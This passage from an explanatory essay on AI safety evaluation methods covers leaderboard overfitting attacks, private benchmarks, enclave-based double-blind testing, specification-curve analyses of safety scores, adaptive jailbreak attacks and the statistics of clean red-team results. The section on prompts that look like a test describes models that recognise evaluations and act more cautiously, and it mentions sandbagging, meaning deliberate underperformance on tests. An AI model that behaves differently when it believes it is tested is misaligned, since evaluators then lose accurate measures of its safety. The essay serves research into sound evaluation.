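Safety tests often report separate scores for different hazards, and buyers may weigh those hazards differently. Allouah and Duchi show that this weakens the Ladder's protection. For example, one filter might catch every weapons request but no fraud requests, and a later one might catch every fraud request but no weapons requests. If their average scores are the same, a Ladder based on the average would not count the second filter as an improvement, but a bank that cares only about fraud would prefer it. To serve the bank as well, the leaderboard must release more scores, and developers can learn from each release.

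For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size still grows with log *k*. But if users can weight the criteria however they like, and the number of criteria grows even as slowly as log *k*, the necessary test size grows with √*k*, as in the general adaptive problem. The same is true if the leaderboard shows only which model is approximately best.

Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on saved results from four benchmarks of general ability. Their attack used random rules to choose which of two existing models answered each question, then took a vote among the rules that the feedback favoured. One version of the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. The other saw a submission's score on each task, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on every task and better on one. The table gives the share of 250 trials in which the final combination ranked first on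 the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking.

| Benchmark | Attacker sees overall records only | Attacker sees task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final combination never ranked first on the held-back questions, so every one of these wins was false. On HELM Capabilities, withholding improvements of half a point or less cut the rate to 8.4% for overall records but only to 66.8% for task scores.

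These were deliberate attacks with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Their remedy, the Frontier Ladder, releases a set of scores only if it clearly beats the earlier ones under some weighting, and adds noise to what it releases. Requiring a larger minimum improvement also hides some real improvements.

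### AILuminate's two sets

AILuminate is a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes companies and academics. The current MLCommons page lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts per language. An earlier paper, *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), described a more restricted practice set, with 10% openly available and the rest on request.

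MLCommons drew the practice and private sets at random from one pool of newly written prompts, so they should be equally difficult. Comparing scores on the two sets would therefore be close to the matched comparison that refusal benchmarks otherwise lack. If a model gave violating answers to 5% of prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about half a percentage point between the sets. Ghosh and colleagues reported that MLCommons had a policy of periodically adding new prompts and checking whether scores on new and old ones differed. However, MLCommons does not appear to have published any comparison of scores on the practice and private sets.

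The gap between a model's practice and private scores could overstate or understate overfitting. MLCommons trained its automated judge partly on answers to practice prompts, so the judge may make more mistakes on answers to private ones. Its mistakes are mostly false alarms, which could make a model look less safe on the private set even without overfitting. But the suppliers were allowed to write several variants of one original prompt, and a random draw can put one in the practice set and another in the private set. Training on the first would then also improve the model's score on the second, so the gap would understate overfitting.

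The benchmark gives each model one of five grades overall and for each of 12 hazards, which helps because a grade reveals much less than a percentage. But a developer has more ways to improve with thirteen grades than with one, and Ghosh and colleagues' checklist of safeguards shows that MLCommons had not adopted a strict limit on the number of evaluations per developer.

### The double-blind pilot

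Keeping prompts secret is hardest when the model is secret too. Developers rarely share their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so an outside evaluator usually has to send her prompts to the developer's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a way around this on behalf of Google DeepMind. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

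The method uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that the computer's owner can't read. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the running software. One party starts the enclave, and both check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and her own code. Each side reviews the other's code. Parts of the code can stay hidden if they use only functions from an approved list and have no network access. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

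AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial, in 2024, used public material, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

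The pilot did not fully implement the design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken a great deal of engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than Isaac and colleagues suggest when they write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

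The technical report contains no safety scores. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google its findings confidentially, including some small-scale figures. The pilot showed that two organisations could run such a test, but it provides no evidence on whether Gemini does worse on prompts its developer has never seen. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%, based on NVIDIA's measurements, and say that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacle.

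An enclave also doesn't prevent leakage through scores. A developer can learn little from a single confidential report, but if an evaluator reported scores for every new version of a model, the developer could use them to choose between versions, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, has no fixed set of questions to memorise. Users write their own prompts, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes a way to gain an advantage there. It reports that Meta tested 27 private variants in the months before it released Llama 4. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) adds that Meta reportedly published only the strongest.

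A company can reasonably release its best variant. But as with the best of the 20 stage-play disguises, part of the top score may be luck, and readers can't tell how much without seeing the other 26 scores or testing that variant again. Fresh prompts did not solve this problem, because the bias came from choosing what to publish.

Multiple entries also weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An organiser who relies on the Ladder must therefore count all of a company's variants as one participant.

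Truong and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena showed proprietary models to users more often than open ones and kept them on the site longer. Developers of proprietary models therefore got more feedback from the same supposedly neutral test.

### What secrecy costs

Researchers found the request for dating-app tips and the broken coding tasks because they could read the test items. Outsiders can't read a private set, so they have to rely on the owner's checks. For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues report that 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, across four languages. Together they checked at most 750 prompts, while the English sets alone contain 24,000.

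MLCommons also keeps the judge secret, withholding its exact models, training data and rules, because a developer with a copy could block every answer the judge would mark as a violation. That is a sensible precaution, but Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have seen, and its error band can span several grades. MLCommons (2026) cites research by Messing that attributes 44% to 61% of the variance in safety scores to evaluators disagreeing about particular items. MLCommons plans to send the most doubtful cases to human reviewers. Outsiders could learn a lot from those items but can't see which ones they are.

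Secret prompts can also leak. Truong and colleagues contrast AI tests with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A student remembers only a few questions, but testing a model through a company's API, the interface other programs use to access it, sends the company every prompt in full. The company can log the prompts, and they may later end up in training data by accident. Contracts that forbid logging reduce this risk, but testers must trust the company to honor them. SEAL, a private leaderboard run by Scale AI, excludes models that may already have received its prompts.

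Even prompts that never leak lose value once almost every model passes them. MLCommons plans to use statistics on how well each prompt distinguishes between models to decide which ones to retire, and to replace those from its reserve. Each replacement can shift the distribution of prompts, which may change a model's grade even if the model stays the same.

The owner of a private benchmark may also have a financial interest in the results. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI sells training data to developers whose models it might rank. If the same staff write both the training data and the test, a client's model could do well because the kinds of task are familiar, even if no one leaks a question.

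Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. They cite the SAT as a model because the College Board hides the live questions but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The recommendation is sound for prompts but less clear for scoring. They count the rule for marking answers and the method for combining marks as private content, but they also say that the public needs to know how scores are derived. Because the judge can change an attack success rate so much, the judge's owner should at least publish its error rates for each tested model, measured against human labels. MLCommons could do this without releasing the judge. It could also publish prompts after retiring them, so that outsiders could check old results.

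### Prompts that look like a test

An enclave can hide prompts from a developer's staff, but the model still has to process them. If they resemble prompts from other safety tests, the model may recognise the test, even if it has never seen those exact prompts, and behave more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, distinguishes this awareness from sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Targeted sandbagging requires this awareness, but a model can have it without sandbagging.

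AILuminate's prompts could plausibly be recognisable as test prompts. Contractors wrote them to imitate two kinds of user, one who asks for something harmful outright and one who adds a simple excuse, such as being an AI safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues decided against using prompts from real users without their knowledge, for privacy reasons. They compared the length of their prompts with the length of real chatbot users' prompts, but marked a fuller statistical comparison as not done in their checklist.

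Comparing scores on the practice and private prompts would not reveal this problem. Both sets have the same style, so a model that became cautious whenever it recognised that style would do equally well on both. A better test would be to put the same harmful aims into prompts that resemble ordinary use and check whether the model still refuses. This needs the same kind of paired rewording that exposed the reliance on alarming words. A lower refusal rate could still mean either that the model missed the harm in the ordinary-looking requests or that it no longer suspected a test.

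### Choices that remain open

The number of forking paths a locked test set closes depends on who runs it and what else they fix in advance. Suppose the red-teamer with the stage-play disguise sends her finished attack to an evaluator, who runs it once on secret requests. She can't drop the requests on which it failed, or choose among 20 versions by their scores on those requests. But if the evaluator returns all the answers, she can still score them with several judges and report the highest success rate. The evaluator can prevent this by returning only the success rate under a judge named in advance.

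| Choice | Does a locked set settle it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests to count | For the developer, but not for the evaluator | A fixed list, with a dated record |
| How many versions to submit | No | A limit for each company, or restricted feedback |
| Temperature, system prompt and number of attempts | No | Written test conditions |
| Judge and cutoff | No | A scoring rule fixed before the test, with published error rates |
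| Which results to publish | No | A public list of every submission and its result |

MLCommons already has rules for some of this. A company that advertises an AILuminate grade must keep the model weights, system prompt and safety features that MLCommons tested, and must state the benchmark version. But MLCommons let companies that sponsored the initial work choose whether to appear in its first published results, so readers can't assume those results are a complete list.

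Secrecy also hides the evaluator's choices from outsiders. She can select prompts from a reserve, discard those she considers flawed, or adjust the judge after reading some answers, each time for a good reason. To rule this out without revealing the prompts, she could publish her scoring rule and a cryptographic hash of the prompt list before the test. A hash is a short code computed from the list, so an auditor who later gets access to the list could recompute the code and confirm that the prompts had not changed.

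## What does multiverse analysis reveal about a safety score?

An evaluator who fixes her prompts, judge, number of tries and test conditions in advance still reports only one specification. Readers can't tell from that whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result, which is what a multiverse analysis is meant to show.

### Building the set of specifications

*Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated multiverse analysis on a published study by Durante and colleagues, who had asked 275 women about their religious beliefs, relationships and menstrual cycles. Durante's team reported that single women were less religious on fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

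Before running that test, the team had to sort the women's answers into categories. Steegen et al. listed five steps at which another choice would have been reasonable: which days count as fertile (five options), how to estimate the date of the next period (two), who counts as single (three), whether to exclude women with unusual cycle lengths (three), and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two). That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped 60 that were inconsistent because they used a woman's own estimate of her cycle length at one step and a calculated length at another. They ran the original test on the remaining 120 versions of the data. Seven gave a significant result, where six would be expected if fertility had no effect.

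Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternative options from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators, which makes it hard for the original team to call those options unreasonable. Steegen et al. also kept the original statistical test and stress that their 120 versions are only part of a larger multiverse.

Some combinations of analysis choices fail to produce any result. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report these failures too, since published papers usually leave them out. In a safety test, the equivalent is an answer that the scoring program can't read. An evaluator can count such answers as unsafe or drop them, and the multiverse should include both options.

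### A conclusion that holds and one that doesn't

Suppose the researcher testing the stage-play disguise extends her study to two models, two judges, and limits of one and ten tries. She also sends 100 requests with no disguise. The table shows invented success rates for the eight specifications, ordered by the stage play's lead over the older trick.

| Judge | Model | Tries | No disguise | Older trick | Stage play | Lead over no disguise | Lead over older trick |
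|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A | 10 | 14% | 55% | 46% | +32 | −9 |
| Strict | B | 10 | 9% | 39% | 33% | +24 | −6 |
| Strict | A | 1 | 5% | 27% | 24% | +19 | −3 |
| Strict | B | 1 | 3% | 17% | 18% | +15 | +1 |
| Lenient | A | 10 | 31% | 70% | 74% | +43 | +4 |
| Lenient | B | 10 | 22% | 51% | 58% | +36 | +7 |
| Lenient | B | 1 | 8% | 25% | 36% | +28 | +11 |
| Lenient | A | 1 | 12% | 38% | 52% | +40 | +14 |

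The stage play beats undisguised requests in all eight specifications, and each difference would be significant on its own. Its advantage over the older trick is much less secure, since the older trick does better in three of the eight. Her first study happened to use the specification in the last row, which favours the stage play most.

*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) explains how to read and test such results. It recommends including only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. In a specification curve of the last column, the four lowest results would come from the strict judge and the four highest from the lenient judge, so the results differ mainly because of the choice of judge. The researcher would learn more from having people label a sample of answers than from sending more requests.

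The eight results are not independent, because both judges score the same answers and the first try is also one of the ten. Simonsohn and his co-authors therefore test all the specifications together. Method Atlas' *Specification Curve* describes a common version of the test. Here, the researcher would randomly reassign the labels "stage play" and "older trick" among the requests, recalculate all eight differences and record their median. After several hundred reshuffles, she would know how large a median to expect by chance. Each reshuffle preserves the overlap between the specifications, so the test accounts for it. Her actual median of 2.5 points would be unremarkable, since chance alone could easily shift a single difference by 7 points.

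HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis* points out that a joint test can also detect an effect when some specifications are not significant. But rejecting the hypothesis of no effect in any specification doesn't show that the effect exists in the one a reader cares about. Simonsohn and his co-authors tried their method on three findings from two papers, one about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and the other about hurricanes with female names. They judged one finding robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

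### Six models, with and without scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used these methods on safety scores. Most safety benchmarks put questions directly to a model, but many companies run their models inside a scaffold, a program that decides what the model sees and what happens to its answers. Gringras wanted to know whether scores from direct questioning still apply inside a scaffold.

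He tested six leading models of February 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias and TruthfulQA for common falsehoods. A third measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which check that a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. None of them measures jailbreaks, but scoring them involves many of the same choices as scoring jailbreaks.

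Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

Gringras registered his hypotheses and analysis on the Open Science Framework before collecting the data. He collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, about 81% of the total, against an answer key. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the rest after a cleaning step removed signs of which scaffold and model had produced them.

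He also registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. With 60,000 answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so he needed a separate test of whether a difference was too small to matter. He counted a scaffold as equivalent to direct questioning if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay entirely between −2 and +2 points.

The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of safe answers compared with direct questioning. The benchmark rows compare only questions that a model answered in both set-ups.

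| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Across all four benchmarks combined, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed the equivalence test, although both differences were statistically significant. Map-reduce clearly failed. But only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed individually. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall mainly because its losses on BBQ nearly cancel its gains elsewhere.

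### Two specification curves

Gringras's main specification curve has 18 specifications. It varies the benchmarks (all four, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest and OR-Bench), the models (all six, all but Claude Opus 4.6, or all but DeepSeek), and whether unreadable answers count as unsafe or are excluded. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. An exploratory curve varies nine choices across five models, which makes 384 specifications, 256 of them with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer in 249 of those 256, and significantly so in 233.

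The multi-agent result was much less stable. The main estimate was a small but significant fall in safety, and the difference was significant in 15 of the 18 main specifications. But in the exploratory curve, 74.2% of specifications showed a significant improvement. A researcher who reported only one specification could honestly have published either conclusion.

The benchmark results suggest why. With each benchmark weighted by its number of answers, leaving out BBQ turns the multi-agent scaffold's loss of 0.8 points into a gain of about 2.3. Leaving out TruthfulQA instead increases the loss to about 3.2. The main curve always includes both benchmarks, so it could not show this.

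The same omission makes the map-reduce result look more robust than it is. The size of the overall drop depends heavily on TruthfulQA, without which it would shrink from 7.3 points to 2 or less. The exploratory curve still gives good reason to think that map-reduce lowers the average score on these benchmarks. But none of the 18 specifications varied which benchmarks were included, so "18 out of 18" is weak evidence about the effect of that choice.

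The fall may reflect how map-reduce split the questions rather than the models becoming less safe. Map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so the model answered the parts without the options and saw them again only at the end. When Gringras restored the options in a test of five models on 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none.

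### Answer format and scoring

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested answer format separately. He gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy. They scored 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test he included for comparison. He found no clear difference on a small control test of facts about AI. On the other four tests, format shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. The average effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were under one point.

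The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in the multiple-choice version (57%, against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 led in the open-ended version (75% against 60%). Each model answered only 70 sycophancy questions in each format, under two set-ups, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The multiple-choice answers were scored with an answer key and the open-ended ones by a language model, so some of the differences may come from the judge rather than the question format.

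Gringras measured the effect of scoring more directly by grading the same answers with both the language-model judge he had registered and a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. The keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings he compared. For example, DeepSeek's score on borderline requests fell by 14.2 points under the keyword program but rose by 3.6 under the judge. The program also flagged leaks of harmful information in 39.3% of the intermediate steps inside scaffolds, compared with 4.4% for the judge. The two methods agreed only on the fall in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce, which was 15.3 points by one and 13.7 by the other.

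Gringras attributes the errors to scaffolds' long passages of reasoning, which the program misclassifies as partial compliance. The language-model judge is also imperfect. A second model, Opus 4.6, agreed with about 95% of its verdicts in a sample, but two models can make the same mistake.

### What the registration exposed

An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* used the keyword program for its results, although Gringras had registered the language-model judge. He later returned to the judge. The paper now includes a log of departures from the plan, and he discloses others in the text. The most important departures are below.

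| Gringras's plan | What he did |
|---|---|
| Test sycophancy with a set of published questions | Discovered that the questions tested facts about AI, registered new ones in an addendum, and kept the old ones as a control |
| Analyse the results with a mixed model that gives each question its own baseline | Used a logistic regression that adjusts the standard errors for repeated questions |
| Run about 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 permutations | Ran 18 main and 384 exploratory specifications |
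| Allow scaffolded answers up to 2,048 tokens | Set the limit to 1,024 by mistake |
| Test five models | Added Mistral Large 2 |
| Use new questions in a follow-up experiment | Reused 600 questions from the main study and did not run the registered tests |

The sycophancy mistake was serious, because one of the original questions asked whether the model used a "self-attention mechanism", which has nothing to do with flattering a user. The original plan was on file, so readers can see that the new questions came later. But registration didn't prevent the mistake, just as registering vague outcomes in economics didn't prevent p-hacking.

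The change of statistical model probably matters little for map-reduce, where the effect is large, but it could matter for the two scaffolds with effects under one point. Gringras did not fit the registered model for comparison, so readers can't check whether the change affected the results.

The missing specifications matter more to the claim of robustness. He had listed 29 choices that could vary, but the main curve varies only three of them and the exploratory curve nine. He also reports no joint test of either curve, so readers know how many specifications were significant but not how often that many would be significant by chance.

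The token limit may also have affected the scores. In about 42% of Gemini's logged answers on the refusal benchmark, the final response was at least 1,000 tokens long, so the limit probably cut many of them short.

The registration also shows which predictions failed. Of his four predictions about individual benchmarks, Gringras confirmed only that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. He had chosen TruthfulQA as a control, expecting scaffolds to make no difference on it, but it accounted for most of the map-reduce effect. Without the registered prediction, he could have presented TruthfulQA as the obvious place to look for harm.

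### One tested model helped build the test

Gringras built most of his testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. When he left Opus 4.6 out of the analysis, the map-reduce effect shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained highly significant. The small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer significant.

Leaving out one model can't correct for software that suits that model's style of answering. Llama 4, for instance, often reasons at length before it answers. When the scoring program took the last answer in each response instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. If a model helps write such rules, they could favor that model without anyone intending it. Gringras used the same rules for every model and published the code, but he says another team should repeat the study with software built by a different model.

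A multiverse analysis also can't detect an error that all its specifications share. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, Gringras's scoring program looked for a capital letter as the model's answer and sometimes picked up the pronoun "I". This produced a 48-point gap between two products, which shrank to 15 points when he fixed the program. He found the error by reading the raw answers, after the specification curve had failed to reveal it.

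### One model, many conclusions

Vaccaro used a multiverse to show how much conclusions about a model's behaviour can differ. She tested for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Her 2,430 specifications covered every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

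Vaccaro scored each model on an index where 0 means no anchoring. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could select three models from different companies, show that all three are anchored, and describe this as a robustness check. Vaccaro calls this an "illusion of robustness" because the researcher could have chosen three others that showed no anchoring.

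Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models are subject to anchoring. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between models or questions. For example, a model may be anchored on one question but not on another, and averaging the two results would hide that.

Evaluation choices can also change a score when the model stays the same. In *One Model Many Scores* (2023), Simson, Pfisterer and Kern studied models that predict whether people have public health insurance. They listed the decisions that developers make, often without noticing, while designing and evaluating such a model, and calculated fairness scores for the alternatives. The same model could receive very different fairness scores depending on how it was evaluated. They warn that a company could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation, which they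 call "fairness hacking". A company could similarly make a model look resistant to jailbreaks by choosing a judge that misses many successful ones.

### When AI agents do the analysis

The multiverses above contain only options the researchers thought of. Another approach is to give many analysts the same data and question and compare their analyses. Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players with darker skin) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

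AI agents make such studies much easier to run. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents each tested six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one stock-market fund. The agents disagreed about the best method even though they were copies of the same model. Peer review left their disagreement almost unchanged, which suggests that it did not come mainly from mistakes that reviewers would catch.

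*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also varied the underlying model and the persona, meaning the analytical outlook assigned in each agent's instructions. Both systematically affected the conclusions. According to Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, the spread was comparable to that among human teams. An AI reviewer judged 86% of the reports sound, and both effects persisted among those reports. An evaluator who writes the instructions for all her agents could therefore steer the result, however many agents she uses and even if every analysis passes review.

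The agents also made choices that a fixed list would have missed. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the agents' work in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* did not fit the categories on a prepared list, and that one such choice changed a conclusion. Their software therefore starts from the agents' code and written reports instead of a list. It extracts the choices and groups those that answer the same question. It can also find choices that appear in the code but not in the report.

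These studies concern ordinary data analysis, and none tested a safety benchmark. Agents could help find overlooked choices in a red-teaming study, such as how to treat answers that the model cuts off halfway, but someone would still have to decide which choices were reasonable.

### Choosing the specifications

That decision gives researchers another way to influence the result. The stage play beats the older trick in 5 of the 8 invented specifications, or 63%. Adding another lenient judge that gave the same verdicts as the first would make it 9 of 12, or 75%, while adding another strict judge instead would make it 6 of 12, or 50%. The researcher would learn nothing new about the attacks in either case, which is why Simonsohn and his co-authors exclude redundant specifications.

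Too many specifications can be as misleading as a biased selection. Balaji and colleagues cite Del Giudice and Gangestad's argument that most multiverse analyses don't justify treating their alternatives as interchangeable, and that an uncurated multiverse can become an analytic "black hole". Adding ten poor judges to two good ones would make almost any safety finding look fragile, and a company could do this to cast doubt on an unwelcome result.

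Researchers have proposed several safeguards. Steegen et al. take options from earlier papers, which works well where a field has settled habits but would bring outdated keyword judges into a jailbreak study. In *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025), Heyman and colleagues suggest asking independent raters which options are reasonable. Linde and colleagues favour a small multiverse of the most important choices, partly because each extra analysis takes time and money. Like Short and colleagues, they want researchers to preregister the multiverse.

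An evaluator who has stored the models' answers to a safety test can easily try other judges, cutoffs and exclusion rules, but trying other prompts, scaffolds or numbers of tries requires new answers. A multiverse analysis limited to choices that need no new answers can therefore leave out the ones that affect the score most. Gringras's main curve covered only choices he could make after collecting the answers, so it left out the format of the questions, which moved some scores by nearly 20 points.

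### Averages and worst cases

Even a well-chosen multiverse can mislead if the researcher reduces it to an average. Under map-reduce, average resistance to sycophancy rose by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that uses Opus 4.6 with map-reduce would not learn about that model's drop from the average. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek's score fell by 37.8 points, about five times the overall fall of 7.3 points.

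Gringras also estimated how reliably a single score over all four benchmarks and set-ups would separate safer models from less safe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Five models are too few to show whether such a score is nearly useless or quite reliable, so he advises against using it to decide whether to release a model.

Vaccaro suggests that researchers who preregister a multiverse could also commit to reporting the worst case. This suits safety better than an average, because an attacker will use whatever works best. Reporting the worst case makes sense only for choices that the attacker controls, such as how a request is disguised, the number of tries and sometimes the model's settings. The attacker doesn't control the judge, and reporting the highest success rate over several judges would often pick the judge with the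 most false alarms. If the judges disagree, the evaluator should report each one's result and check a sample of answers by hand.

In the invented study, an attacker with ten tries against model A would do best with the older trick if the strict judge is right (a 55% success rate) and with the stage play if the lenient judge is right (74%). Averaging all eight specifications puts the stage play about 2 points ahead, but the defender of model A can't tell from that average which attack is more dangerous or how often it works. The evaluator should retest the strongest attack on new requests before reporting its success rate as the worst case.

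## Can a study be planned in advance when the attacker must adapt?

Preregistration asks a researcher to fix her method before she sees any results. But a fair test of a defence seems to need an attacker who studies the defence, sees which prompts it blocks and changes her approach until something works. An attack designed or adjusted for a particular defence is called adaptive, and a test without one can be almost worthless. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack that succeeded 96% of the time against a defence whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks.

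Preregistration would not have fixed the problem with the 2% figure. The developers could have registered the fixed attacks, the judge and the analysis, followed the plan exactly, and still reported a figure that was accurate only for those attacks, when a serious attacker would also try others.

But letting the attacker change anything also lets the researcher bias the results. She could spend a month attacking a rival's defence and an afternoon attacking her own, or stop as soon as the gap between them was the one she wanted. Readers couldn't tell these choices from ordinary adaptation.

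### Breaking a defence and measuring it

The conflict between planning and adapting is more serious for some claims than for others. To show that a defence can be broken, a researcher needs only one successful attack, provided that other people can reproduce it and someone has read the model's answer and confirmed that it is harmful. She should record the prompt, the exact versions of the model and the defence, and how often the prompt works when repeated. She doesn't need to have preregistered anything or counted the prompts that failed.

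An attack success rate has no definite value until the researcher has specified the attacker, the budget and the rule for stopping. To show that a defence lowers the rate, she also needs to run the same attacker against the model without the defence, or against a rival defence. If she makes any of these choices after seeing the results, she can change the conclusion.

Nasr and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether defences can be broken, rather than how hard they are to break, so they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics chips doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does. That is a fair standard for a defence whose developers say they have solved the problem, but it is less useful to a company choosing between two defences when a determined attacker can break both. The company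 needs to know the rate at which each one fails against the attackers it expects.

No test can show that a defence can't be broken, which is the claim developers would most like to make. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best fail to prove that the defence is broken. How strongly such a failure supports the defence depends on how many independent trials there were and how good the attacker was.

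### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a researcher runs *n* independent trials and the defence holds in all of them. If the true success rate of the attack were *p*, she would get a clean result with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, or

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 clean trials, and 0.57% after 520, the size of AdvBench.

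Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief from one particular rate to another. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security company and so has a commercial interest in how companies test AI, but anyone can check the calculations. The tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clean result if the defence has the higher rate *p*₁, divided by its probability if the defence has the lower rate *p*₀:

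[ (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀) ]^*n*.

In Kaur's example the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and 138 clean trials are enough to halve the odds in favour of the higher one. The arithmetic is right, because a defence would survive 138 trials 25% of the time at a 1% rate (0.99¹³⁸) and 50% of the time at a 0.5% rate (0.995¹³⁸). Fewer trials would not be enough, since after 137 the ratio of these two probabilities is still slightly above one half.

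Halving the odds is only a small change, though. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of a third. By the 3/*n* rule, 138 clean trials don't even rule out a rate of 2%. Kaur's figures show that stronger conclusions and rarer harms need far more trials. Each column compares the stated rate with half that rate.

| What a clean result would achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
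|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave less than a 5% chance of a clean result at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The last row would suit a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. For the rarest harms, no realistic number of prompts is enough. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

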